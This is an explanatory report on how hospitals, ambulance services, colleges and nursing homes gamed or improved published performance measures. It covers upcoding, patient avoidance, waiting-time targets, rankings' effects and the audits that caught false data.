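New York first released hospitals' adjusted death rates in December 1990. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1995 that the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% between 1989 and 1991. The share recorded as having kidney failure rose from 0.4% to 2.8%, and the share with congestive heart failure from 1.7% to 7.6%. It is unlikely that the patients themselves changed that much in two years.

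Across the state, the actual death rate fell from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992, a drop of 21%, while the risk-adjusted rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a drop of 41%. For the adjusted rate to fall that much further, the expected death rate, which is calculated from patients' recorded risk factors, must have risen by about a third. Some of that rise may have been real, since surgeons everywhere were taking on older and frailer patients. Some of it probably came from more complete records, because nobody had much reason to fill in the forms carefully before the state began to publish results. The rest would be upcoding. The totals can't separate these three causes, which is why New York also audits patients' charts.

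In England, adding a single code to a patient's record could affect a hospital's score more than adding a long list of illnesses. Dr Foster, a health data company, published a mortality ratio for each hospital, calculated as observed deaths divided by expected deaths, times 100. Its model assigned a high risk of death to patients coded as receiving palliative care, which is treatment for comfort instead of cure. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 observed deaths and 1,000 expected deaths, giving it a ratio of 100. If the code raises a typical patient's predicted risk from 10% to 60%, adding it to 400 patients adds 200 expected deaths and lowers the ratio to 83.

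Around 2008, several hospital trusts in the West Midlands began to use the palliative care code much more often, and their mortality ratios fell. One was Mid Staffordshire, later the subject of a public inquiry into appalling neglect of patients. The rise in coding doesn't prove manipulation, because the guidance on when to use the code had recently changed and many people who die in hospital do receive palliative care. But even honest coding can hide a warning that other patients need. If a patient arrives with a treatable illness, deteriorates because of poor care and then receives palliative care, the adjustment treats them as someone who was always likely to die.

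American hospitals had a financial reason to record more illness. In October 2012 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began cutting payments to hospitals whose patients returned within 30 days more often than expected. As with mortality, the "expected" figure depended on recorded diagnoses. Shortly before the penalties began, a new standard for electronic claims let hospitals list about 25 diagnoses per patient, up from about ten. Hospitals listed more diagnoses, which made their patients appear sicker. Christopher Ody and colleagues estimated in Health Affairs in 2019 that this change accounted for about half of the apparent fall in readmissions for the conditions that Medicare targeted. The official measure also draws on a patient's other insurance claims, so the effect on the penalties may have been smaller.

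Most of that episode was not gaming, because hospitals that listed real illnesses in the extra slots were correcting their records. Hospitals can therefore report much more illness without being dishonest, and their adjusted rates can fall without any improvement in care.

Mislabelled infections are harder to explain innocently. Medicare withholds extra payment for certain infections that patients catch in hospital but pays for those they had on arrival. It paid for nearly 60,000 infections a year that hospitals had labelled as already present. By a conservative estimate, over 10,000 of those labels were wrong, at an extra cost of about $200 million. A hospital that hides its infections in this way also has weaker evidence that it needs to prevent them.

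### Outside the count

New York's report card, like many others, counted only deaths that happened in the hospital, so hospitals could lower their published death rates by discharging patients sooner. Some evidence comes from Cleveland, Ohio, where a local programme published hospitals' death rates during the 1990s. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, a systematic review, reports that the death rate after discharge rose while the programme ran, by 3.0 percentage points among heart attack patients, 2.3 among pneumonia patients and 3.8 among stroke patients.

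For heart attacks and pneumonia, the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission, in or out of the hospital, barely changed. Deaths had mostly shifted from before discharge to after it. That is not necessarily bad for patients, since many people would prefer to die at home or in a hospice. Among stroke patients, however, the 30-day death rate rose by 4.3 percentage points. The study followed Cleveland over time without a comparison city, and hospital stays were getting shorter across the country, so it cannot show that the report cards caused either change. It does show that counting only deaths before discharge can be badly misleading.

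Readmission penalties created a similar boundary, because a returning patient counted as a readmission only if the hospital formally admitted them. The hospital could instead keep them "under observation", possibly in the same bed with the same nurses, which made them an outpatient on paper. Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2016 that readmissions for the targeted conditions fell from 21.5% to 17.8% between 2007 and 2015, while observation stays after discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. The rise in observation does not seem to explain the fall in readmissions, because the hospitals where observation grew most were not the ones where readmissions fell most. Other Medicare rules also encouraged observation. Observation can cost patients money, because those days do not count toward the three-day inpatient stay that Medicare requires before it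 pays for a nursing home.

David Himmelstein, a doctor and critic of American health insurance, was harsher. In a statement published by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance, he said payers were often rewarding hospitals for "stretching the truth and avoiding the most difficult patients". On readmissions, the evidence that hospitals altered records is considerably stronger than the evidence that they avoided difficult patients.

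In the early 2000s, the government gave hospitals and ambulance services in England star ratings that depended heavily on waiting times. Chief executives of services with no stars could expect to lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the results in *What's measured is what matters* (2006). The target was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded many responses just under eight minutes and very few just over. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their response times. Services also defined "life-threatening" differently, with some putting fewer than 10% of calls in that category and others more than half.

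Falsifying an ambulance's response time doesn't change when it arrives, but other ways of meeting targets did affect patients. Emergency departments had four hours to deal with each arrival, and some left people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met the target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood report that at least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. The hospital did not need to falsify its waiting times, because it did see new patients sooner, as the government had asked.

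### Turning patients away

If a surgeon refuses to perform a dangerous operation and the patient dies without it, surgical report cards don't count that death. The journalist Robert Kolker, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *The unintended consequences of public reporting of mortality outcomes*, wrote that leading heart surgeons had warned of such refusals before New York released any data.

Risk adjustment may not remove the temptation to avoid very sick patients, even though these patients raise expected deaths as well as actual ones. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons. First, doctors know things that the model leaves out, such as how bad a patient's diabetes is, and can turn away patients whose true risk is higher than predicted. Second, weak surgeons may prefer easy cases, in which their results look much like those of strong surgeons.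 Third, risk-averse doctors may avoid very sick patients even if the predictions are right on average.

Suppose a surgeon has had three deaths in 100 operations, as expected, so their published rate is the state average of 2.5%. They are considering another patient, whose risk of death is correctly predicted at 30%. If the patient dies, the published rate rises to 3.0%; if the patient lives, it falls to 2.3%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average exactly 2.5%, so the risk adjustment is fair. But a surgeon who fears being at the bottom of the list more than they value a slightly higher place will still decline to operate.

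Many surgeons admit to thinking this way. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass, and 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. CTSNet's *One in Three Heart Surgeons Refuse Difficult Operations* reports that 30% of 115 specialists in Britain said they had recommended treatment without surgery to high-risk patients to avoid a poor mortality rating. The title overstates that result, because the 30% would include a surgeon who had done this only once, and the figure doesn't show how many patients missed an operation that would have helped them.

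Dranove and colleagues studied whether report cards changed which patients received surgery. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 on nearly 1.8 million older Americans who had heart attacks and nearly a million who had bypass surgery. New York and Pennsylvania introduced mandatory report cards during that period, so the researchers compared the change in those two states with the change in states without them, a method called difference-in-differences. Heart attack patients were useful to study because ambulances take them to hospital regardless of what surgeons there think about report cards. The researchers could therefore look for changes in who received surgery within a group that hospitals had not selected.

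They measured illness by each patient's hospital spending in the previous year. This measure is crude, since most patients had no such spending, but a hospital can't improve its score by altering the previous year's bills.

| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
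| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients in the two report-card states became healthier. With other factors held constant, the shift was between 4% and 5%, depending on the measure and on when the reports are assumed to have started having an effect. In New York's own records, however, bypass patients seemed to be getting sicker. The two sets of figures cover somewhat different patients and years, but they are consistent with the suspicion that part of the increase in recorded illness came from how the forms were filled in rather than from sicker patients.

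The rate of bypass surgery after heart attacks rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, on a base of about 13%. The entire increase went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients, who had been in hospital that year, received no more bypasses and fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon instead of surgery. Their angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points, on a base of 8.8%. Unlike with upcoding, patients' health suffered, and the sicker patients returned to hospital with heart failure more often, by about two percentage points on a base of 9.4%.

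Some of the sorting may have helped patients. A small hospital that sends its hardest cases to a better one improves its own score, but those patients may also get better care. In the two states, bypass patients at teaching hospitals remained about as sick as before, and the shift toward healthier patients happened at other hospitals. Dranove and colleagues think such matching occurred, but found that delays and missed treatment outweighed its benefits for sick patients. They caution that they measured only the first few years and assumed that no other change in the two states explains the difference.

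### Why the Duke study found no loss of access

Five years earlier, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues at Duke University had also used Medicare data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (1998). The share of New York's older bypass patients who had their operation in another state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992, when it should have risen if New York's surgeons were refusing patients. Older heart attack patients in New York also became more likely to receive a bypass, and deaths after the operation fell faster than in the rest of the country.

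The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that bypass surgery became more common. The Duke researchers took the rise as evidence that access had not suffered. Dranove and colleagues separated patients by how sick they were and found that the entire rise was among healthier patients, so those most at risk of being refused surgery gained nothing. The findings on travel may also be compatible. Cutler and colleagues mention a 1996 study by Nowamagbe Omoigui and others, who found that more high-risk bypass patients were transferred out of New York after the reports began. Fewer patients may have left in total while those who did leave were sicker.

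The studies also cover different years. Duke's data end in 1992, when New York started to publish results for individual surgeons, and surgeons presumably have more reason to refuse a patient when their own names are on the list. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reported at the time that the Duke researchers acknowledged two limits: surgeons might have changed their habits since then, and the findings might not hold for patients under 65. Dranove and colleagues had two more years of data and a second state. They also followed patients who never had an operation. This matters because if surgeons choose healthier patients, deaths among those they operate on will fall even if the surgery is no better. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as earlier researchers had, they too found falling mortality.

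The later study is more convincing on whether the sickest patients lost treatment, because it measured those patients. But in its main comparison, the sicker patients' chance of a bypass hardly changed. It fell clearly, by about one percentage point, only when the comparison was limited to Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. The evidence for a decline in angioplasty is stronger.

Cutler and colleagues found a different pattern when they looked at individual hospitals in New York. A hospital the state named as having unusually high mortality lost about five bypass patients a month over the next year, or roughly 10% of its cases. These hospitals lost low-risk patients, while their number of high-risk patients didn't change significantly. Hospitals that protected their scores by refusing the sick would be expected to lose high-risk patients instead. Cutler and colleagues suggest that healthier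 patients had more time to shop around, or that surgeons who did routine cases had left.

Upcoding complicates that result, because Cutler and colleagues sorted patients by risk factors that the hospitals themselves had recorded. If a hospital with poor scores began to describe its patients as sicker, it would appear to lose low-risk patients and keep its high-risk ones, even if it was turning some of the sickest away. Relabelling patients would not reduce their total number, which fell, so it can't fully explain the result, but it could hide some refusals.

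Angioplasty, which New York has reported on since 1992, also provides evidence of avoidance. KALW (2012), a San Francisco public radio station, reported that older heart attack patients were about 20% less likely to receive angioplasty in New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, which all published results, than in nearby states that did not. Doctors in those three states might have been more cautious anyway, but a 2006 rule change offered a better test. New York stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts are too weak to supply the body with enough blood, because officials feared that doctors were avoiding them (Medical Xpress (2016)). Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* says that treatment of these patients then increased but remained below the level in states without public reports. Doctors may have kept their old habits, or doubted that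 a given patient would qualify for the exclusion.

The disagreement continues. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, August 2026), a narrative review of work published since 2000, concludes that public reporting has modestly improved some outcomes but may also lead surgeons to avoid high-risk cases. The review doesn't combine the studies statistically, so it can't estimate the size of either effect. Researchers have now fairly well established that this avoidance happens, but not how many patients it has harmed.

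### Darryl Young's year

A score can also influence how a hospital cares for a patient after treatment. American regulators and patients judge transplant programmes largely by the share of recipients who are alive one year after the operation. Darryl Young received a heart transplant at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey in September 2018, but he suffered brain damage and never woke up.

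Caroline Chen of ProPublica obtained recordings of staff meetings. She reported in October 2019 that the programme's survival rate had fallen below the national average and that its director feared federal scrutiny. The director told the team that they needed to keep Young alive at least until June 30, when a reporting period ended. The recordings also show him telling staff not to raise palliative care with the family before the first anniversary of the transplant. He conceded that this was unethical, but argued that the programme could not save anyone if regulators shut it down. Young's sister told ProPublica that the doctors had not properly informed the family about his condition or their choices.

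The hospital said it was reviewing the programme, and the director went on leave. Federal inspectors later concluded that the hospital had placed patients in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious finding they can make. The finding covered failures in the care of Young and other transplant patients.

The survival figure would have been accurate, since Young was alive on the date used to measure survival, and an auditor who checked it against his chart would have found no error. Mislabelled infections and rewritten ambulance times leave false entries that someone can find. At Newark, the evidence that the score had influenced Young's treatment was in the doctors' conversations, which became public because somebody had recorded them.

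## How much was gaming, how much was real improvement, and did it pay?

Researchers rarely have recordings of a hospital's meetings. They usually have only the numbers, and must work out from them how much of a better score reflects real improvement. They can't do this from the score alone, so they need something to compare it with.

### Three comparisons

One option is to compare the published measure with another measure of the same thing that nobody publishes or rewards. If only the published measure improves, gaming is a likely explanation. Dranove and colleagues used this approach, judging how ill bypass patients were from the previous year's hospital spending, which surgeons could not alter. The method fails if institutions neglect something that neither measure covers.

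Later outcomes are another check on whether an improvement was real. If a hospital has become safer, fewer of its patients should die the next year. But a hospital that games its score the same way every year will also keep reporting good results, so the data on later outcomes has to come from a source the hospital doesn't control, such as death certificates.

Researchers can also make comparisons with places that had no ranking or target, as Dranove and colleagues did using difference-in-differences. This removes trends that both places share, such as better surgical technique, but the result can depend heavily on which place the researchers choose. The Duke study found that deaths after bypass surgery fell faster in New York than in the country as a whole. William Ghali and others, whom Cutler and colleagues cite, compared New York with Massachusetts, which had no report cards at the time,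 and found no significant difference between the two states' declines from 1990 to 1992.

### New York's worst-rated hospitals

Cutler and colleagues followed individual hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999, so they didn't have to choose a comparison state. Before the state named certain hospitals as having unusually high mortality, those hospitals had an average adjusted death rate of 3.82%. The rate fell by 1.2 percentage points in the year after the announcement and stayed down for two more years. At a hospital doing 50 bypasses a month, that would mean about seven fewer deaths a year.

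The true gain was probably smaller. A hospital can be on the list partly through bad luck, and the comparison period includes the bad years that put it there, so some of the fall is likely to be luck evening out. The adjustment also relied on illnesses that the hospitals recorded, so upcoding could have made the gain look larger.

Some of the improvement may have come from surgeons who stopped operating. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Their departure is good for patients if the reports identified the right surgeons. Epstein warned that mislabelling a surgeon would be "extraordinarily disruptive" (quoted in The Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*).

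The reports contained useful information. Patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. If the scores had mostly reflected gaming, they probably wouldn't have predicted deaths that well, although a surgeon who always turned away hard cases would keep having few deaths.

Patients made surprisingly little use of this information. Jha and Epstein found no link between performance and later market share. Cutler and colleagues found that the worst-rated hospitals lost patients, but hospitals that the state named among the best gained no detectable number. A New York hospital therefore had more reason to avoid the bottom of the list than to reach the top.

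Individual surgeons had somewhat more at stake. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2004), in *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities*, studied 13,078 older patients who had bypasses in 1991 and 1992, before and after the state published surgeons' own death rates. They split each surgeon's rate into a part that patients could have guessed, for example from the surgeon's hospital and years of experience, and a remainder that only the report revealed. Before publication, the remainder had almost no influence on which surgeon patients chose. Afterwards, each extra percentage point in the remainder lowered a surgeon's odds of being chosen by about 6%.

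The median surgeon in the first report had a rate of 3.5%, and the worst tenth had rates of about 10% or more. If patients had known about none of that gap beforehand, a surgeon at 10% would have odds about a third lower than the median surgeon's.

### Shorter waits in England

England's waiting-time targets show more clearly how gaming and improvement can happen together. From 2000 the government set a maximum wait for non-emergency hospital treatment and tightened it in steps, from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. It published hospitals' results, and managers who missed the target could lose their jobs. Scotland shared England's health policy until 1999, then kept a 12-month guarantee without comparable penalties. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the two countries between 1997 and 2004.

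| Measure | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile | 55 days shorter |
| Wait at the 10th percentile | About 1 day longer |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11% higher |
| Emergency admissions and length of stay | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 points lower (average 1.7%) |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 points lower (average 15.8%) |

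The shorter waits were real for the patients hospitals treated. Official figures left out any time when a hospital had "suspended" a patient as not ready for surgery. Propper and colleagues counted all the time from the decision to admit until admission, so a suspension could not shorten the wait they measured.

The lower death rates are weaker evidence. Heart attack patients don't join a waiting list, so something else in England was probably improving too. When Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals with one another, those under more pressure from the target had neither more nor fewer deaths. There is little reason to think the targets saved lives, though they don't seem to have harmed the patients hospitals treated.

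Hospitals also took patients off the count. The researchers measured pressure as the share of waiting patients who would breach the target unless treated within three months. For each extra percentage point, a hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, removed 14 more from its waiting list and suspended eight more, so it took roughly one extra patient off the count for every two extra it treated.

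Some of those removals were legitimate, since patients die or get treatment elsewhere, and a hospital under pressure has good reason to take them off its list. Propper and colleagues concluded that this was probably not gaming in the sense of making patients worse off. But a hospital can game its figure without harming anyone, for example by suspending someone who is ready for surgery, which improves the figure without getting anyone treated sooner. The death rates also cover only patients admitted to hospital, so they could not show what happened to anyone wrongly removed from the list.

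*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares England with Wales. After 2001, the two countries differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. In this comparison too, waits fell in England relative to Wales.

### The four-hour spike

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour limit in emergency departments using data from all 155 English hospital trusts and found "dramatic" improvements in waits between 2003 and 2006. They looked for the side effects critics had predicted and found no evidence of them. That is hard to reconcile with the ambulances queuing outside some hospitals, unless such practices were too rare or too local to affect national results.

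Data on individual patients show more distortion. The King's Fund, a British health policy institute, cites a 2009 analysis of when patients left emergency departments. Among those admitted to a ward, 66% left in the last ten minutes before the deadline, compared with 21% of all patients. This pattern looks like gaming, but gaming may not fully explain it.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used records from 2011 to 2013. The target applied throughout England, so they had no comparison area. Instead they used a method called bunching, which estimates how waits would have been distributed without the target and attributes the pile-up just before four hours to the target. By this estimate, patients whose waits the target affected left 19 minutes (8%) sooner. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people. Many of the extra patients seem to have been admitted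 just to meet the target, since they used hardly any hospital resources on the ward, yet government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%.

Deaths within 30 days nevertheless fell by 14% among the affected patients. The gain shrank to 3% after a year, which is still large for a rule about waiting. To find the cause, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients and found that the fall in deaths and the effect on waits both varied with how ill patients were. How full the wards were affected how many extra patients doctors admitted, but not how much deaths fell. Shorter waits are therefore a better explanation than the extra admissions.

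All this assumes that staff didn't choose which patients to hurry. The hurried patients were similar to the others in their recorded characteristics, but doctors can see things that aren't in the records. Even if the true effect is much smaller than 14%, a spike at a deadline is poor evidence that nothing improved.

America's readmission penalties also had mixed effects. *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) compared hospitals that faced stronger penalties with those that faced weaker ones. It found that hospitals' responses explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and that better care accounted for about half. An earlier draft gives a change in whom hospitals admitted as the other mechanism. These shares are not easy to reconcile with the estimate by Ody and colleagues that longer lists of diagnoses produced about half of the apparent fall. The two studies used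 different methods, and both splits are approximate.

### What a place was worth

*Reacting to Rankings* (Pope, 2008) estimated how many patients hospitals gained by rising in the U.S. News list, which ranks them separately in each specialty. Moving up one place nationally brought a department about 0.9% more non-emergency Medicare patients. Moving up one place within its state, which usually meant climbing several places nationally, brought 6.8% more. The average department treated 120 such patients in half a year, so one national place brought about one more patient in that time. Departments moved five or six places in a typical year, enough to change their patient numbers by about 5%.

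A better hospital might attract more patients even if nobody read the rankings, so Pope ran several checks. Emergency patients, who have little chance to choose a hospital, did not respond to changes in rank. A hospital's rank next year also did not significantly predict its number of patients this year, even though the data behind that rank were already one to three years old.

Pope estimates that the rankings moved over 15,000 Medicare patients and $750 million between hospitals from 1993 to 2004. Both totals come from scaling up a sample of about a tenth of the ranked departments, nearly half of them in California. The dollar figure is probably too high, because the records list what hospitals charged, and Medicare usually pays less.

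These rewards gave hospitals little reason to manipulate their death rates. U.S. News said that its survey of doctors made up a third of the score, but Pope found that the survey explained over 95% of the differences between hospitals in 2000, because survey results varied much more than death rates. Cutting deaths from the expected number to 20% below it raised a department's score only about as much as persuading one more doctor in every hundred to name it among the top five. Upcoding might have satisfied a state regulator, but advertising to doctors would have been a better way to climb this list.

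*Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) found that moving up one place in U.S. News raised a college's applications by about one percentage point. The study used changes in the ranking formula, which can move a college's rank even when the college hasn't changed. Extra applications are worth less to a selective college, which has a fixed number of places, than extra patients are to a hospital with empty beds. But the college can choose better-qualified students, and it looks more exclusive because it rejects more applicants.

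### Why tiny differences paid well

Luca and Smith also found that ranks had no effect when U.S. News listed the colleges alphabetically, even though readers still had data on each college's quality. Applicants were responding to a college's position on the page. They could have worked out the order from the data, but apparently few did.

The printed guide always had a page break after 50th place. *Perceptions of Institutional Quality* (Meyer, Hanson and Hickman, 2017) found that applications dropped by 2% to 6% just beyond it, while the underlying quality score showed no such drop. For a university with 20,000 applicants, that is 400 to 1,200 fewer applications. The effect was stronger in the earlier years of the 2004–2013 data, when more applicants probably used the printed guide. A study by Reback and Alter also found that a place in the U.S. News top 25 brought 6% to 10% more applications,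 according to The Hechinger Report's *New study quantifies impact of ratings*.

Hospital patients, or the doctors who referred them, also responded more to rank than to scores. U.S. News printed a quality score beside each rank, and when Pope held that score constant, a change in rank still had about the same effect. A hospital therefore gained patients from a tiny improvement that moved it past a rival, but might gain none from a bigger improvement that left its rank unchanged. Pope found that patients responded only slightly more to moves near the top of the list than to moves lower down. Small differences brought big rewards mainly when they moved an institution past a local rival or across a cutoff. An institution just below a cutoff therefore has the most to gain from changing a figure slightly, and a false figure helps it as much as a true one until somebody notices the error.

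### How common was gaming?

In the best-studied cases, hospitals gamed their scores and improved in response to the same pressure, and sometimes the same hospital did both. It is much harder to estimate how many institutions gamed at all. If a share $p$ of $N$ institutions do it and a share $d$ of those get caught, then

$$\text{known cases} = N \times p \times d$$

Nobody knows $d$, the share of offenders who get caught. If 17 of 1,700 ranked colleges have been caught reporting false figures, and all 17 cases are sound, then at least 1% have done it. The true share would be 2% if half of offenders get caught and 30% if one in 30 does, and the known cases are consistent with both.

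The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. One of Columbia's own professors checked its figures and found they were wrong, but a less famous college might never be checked so carefully. The amount of gaming depends just as much on how it is defined. Few colleges may have invented data, but the count would be far higher if it included every class capped at 19 students.

Statistical studies don't show how many institutions gamed the measures, because they estimate average effects. The extra suspensions in England could have come from a few hospitals doing it constantly or from most doing it occasionally. Inspectors came closer to a rate when they found altered response times at about a third of English ambulance services. But that figure covers only one kind of false record, in services whose chief executives feared for their jobs, so applying it to colleges would be a mistake.

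## Which audits caught false or distorted data?

Rankers and regulators run audits to raise $d$, the share of offenders who get caught. An audit's success depends mostly on what the auditor can compare the reported figure with. Payroll ledgers and laboratory results are kept for purposes other than rankings, so an institution can't easily rewrite them to improve its score. A university president's signature lets the ranker hold someone responsible for the figure, but it doesn't help the ranker check whether the figure is true.

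### Nursing homes that counted their own nurses

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars. Brookings (2016) explained that inspectors supplied one part of the rating, but the homes themselves supplied the figures for the other two, staffing and quality measures. The stars affected business, according to a study by Rachel Werner and others that Brookings cites. After the ratings came out, one-star homes lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%.

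Until 2018, nursing homes reported their staffing about once a year, covering the two weeks before an inspection, and managers could sometimes guess when the inspectors were coming. UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* described a study estimating that at least 6% of homes inflated their scores.

In April 2018 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the ratings, switched to payroll records, as the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required. KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* reported that 7 in 10 nursing homes had lower staffing under the new method, by an average of 12%. A quarter of homes had at least one day without a registered nurse in the last three months of 2017. Researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt found similar discrepancies in 15,399 homes, with the largest at for-profit ones, according to the trade publication McKnight’s.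 They also found that staffing jumped in the two weeks around an inspection.

That jump makes the 12% hard to interpret. A home that brought in extra nurses for the inspection could report its staffing truthfully and still mislead families about the rest of the year. The counting rules also changed, and homes must now deduct half an hour for meals from every eight-hour shift, even if the employee works through the break. That alone would cut a home's hours by 6% if it had counted meals before. The new system can also miss overtime by salaried staff. A nursing home trade group said comparing the two methods was like comparing Fahrenheit and Celsius. David Grabowski, one of the Harvard researchers, thought the comparison fair because Medicare used both sets of figures for the same purpose. He is right that the old ratings misled families, but the 12% doesn't measure how much homes lied.

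Many nursing homes kept their star ratings anyway, because CMS rates each home's staffing relative to other homes. If every home exaggerates by the same amount, correcting the figures doesn't change their order.

### What homes could still do

CMS also announced that a nursing home with seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse would drop to one star for staffing. In July 2018 it gave that rating to 1,387 of 15,616 homes, some of which had failed to supply usable payroll data, according to KFF Health News' *1,400 Nursing Homes Get Lower Medicare Ratings Because Of Staffing Concerns*.

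*Some Nursing Homes' Reported Staffing Levels in 2018 Raise Concerns* (2020), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that by the end of the year, 27% fewer homes reported seven or more days with no registered nurse time. But 7% more reported days with some registered nurse time but less than the required eight hours. One hour of a nurse's time on a Sunday was enough to avoid the penalty. Residents are still better off with a nurse for an hour than with none, so this was partly an improvement. Seven years later, CMS was still flagging only the days with no registered nurse when it passed data to state inspectors, according to PALTmed (2025), an association for long-term care clinicians.

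Quarterly averages also hid lower staffing at weekends. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that it was about 17% lower overall and 38% lower for registered nurses.

CMS hires two private firms to audit nursing homes' payroll data. Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Peels Back Curtain on Why Providers Receive PBJ Audits* (2018) listed some past triggers for an audit, such as more than eight nursing hours per resident per day, or one employee with over 400 hours in a month. The home gets five business days to upload its records, and the auditors check a sample. If they find a systematic error, they extrapolate it to the rest of the staff. A home could fail if its reported and verified hours differed by more than 4%, and it then got one star for staffing.

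In the year to March 2019, the auditors examined about 390 nursing homes a quarter and found significant errors at 10% to 19% of them (HHS OIG, *CMS Use of Data on Nursing Home Staffing*, 2021). Of the homes with significant errors, 78% had misreported mealtimes, and for 43% that was the main error. The audits therefore caught a lot of bad bookkeeping, some of which may have been fraud.

HHS OIG called CMS's process for checking nursing homes' staffing data "robust" in 2021, but reversed that verdict in *CMS’s Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026). HHS OIG's auditors checked registered nurses' hours for March 2024 and found unsupported hours in 45 of 100 sampled items. For two more, the homes produced no documents. HHS OIG estimated that about 5% of all reported registered nurse hours lacked support. Some homes had reported hours that nobody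 worked or nurses without a proper licence, while others had left out hours that their staff did work, according to a summary by LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers. HHS OIG also recommended that CMS's auditors verify that homes had fixed the problems found in earlier audits, a recommendation that is still open.

Payroll data made it harder for nursing homes to invent large amounts of staffing, because a home now needs records for each employee. The figures are still not accurate to within a few percent, which matters to a home just below a cutoff.

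### Diagnoses that took residents off the count

One quality measure is the percentage of residents who receive antipsychotic drugs. These drugs can sedate people and raise the risk of death in elderly patients with dementia. CMS leaves residents with schizophrenia out of the measure. A home can therefore improve its score by diagnosing a sedated resident with schizophrenia instead of stopping the drug. If 20 of 100 residents take antipsychotics and the home labels ten of them schizophrenic, its published figure falls from 20% to 11%.

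The New York Times documented questionable diagnoses of this kind in 2021, according to the *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2026) from LTCCC, a group that campaigns for residents. In *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (March 2026), HHS OIG concluded that homes had used such diagnoses to mask misuse of the drugs. It based this conclusion on 40 inspections from 2018 to 2021 that focused on schizophrenia and dementia, according to LeadingAge. The inspections are strong evidence that the practice existed, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it was.

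CMS started auditing nursing homes' schizophrenia diagnoses in 2023. LeadingAge's *What We Know About Schizophrenia Audits* says the audits are meant to target homes where many residents received the diagnosis after admission. This filter is sensible because schizophrenia usually begins before the mid-thirties. Auditors want evidence of symptoms over time and of how the clinician ruled out other conditions, and a checklist of symptoms isn't enough. A home that fails gets one star for its quality measures for six months, which lowers its overall rating by one star (LeadingAge's *CMS Shares Additional Information on Schizophrenia Audits*). Homes can admit errors before the audit.

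LeadingAge could not obtain any pass rates and had heard only anecdotally that few homes pass. A correct diagnosis can lack an explanation in the chart, so even a high failure rate would include homes with poor records as well as homes that falsified diagnoses. The audits also don't cover the choice of drug. HHS OIG reported in 2022 that nursing homes had been giving more anticonvulsants, which can also sedate, while antipsychotic use fell.

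### Surgeons' charts and hospitals' bills

New York's health department checks its heart surgery data by looking for hospitals that report a risk factor unusually often, matching the surgical records against other state databases, and having reviewers compare a sample of cases with the patients' charts. Matching can reveal an operation or a death that a hospital left out. Chart review can catch a hospital that reports lung disease in patients who don't have it.

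Reviewers can't catch a diagnosis that a doctor has already written into the chart on weak evidence. They also need a firm definition of each condition. Chronic lung disease can be anything from a persistent cough to dependence on oxygen, so a reviewer can hardly call the entry false if the form doesn't specify a minimum severity. Reviewers also miss patients whom a surgeon turned away, because those patients have no surgical record to check.

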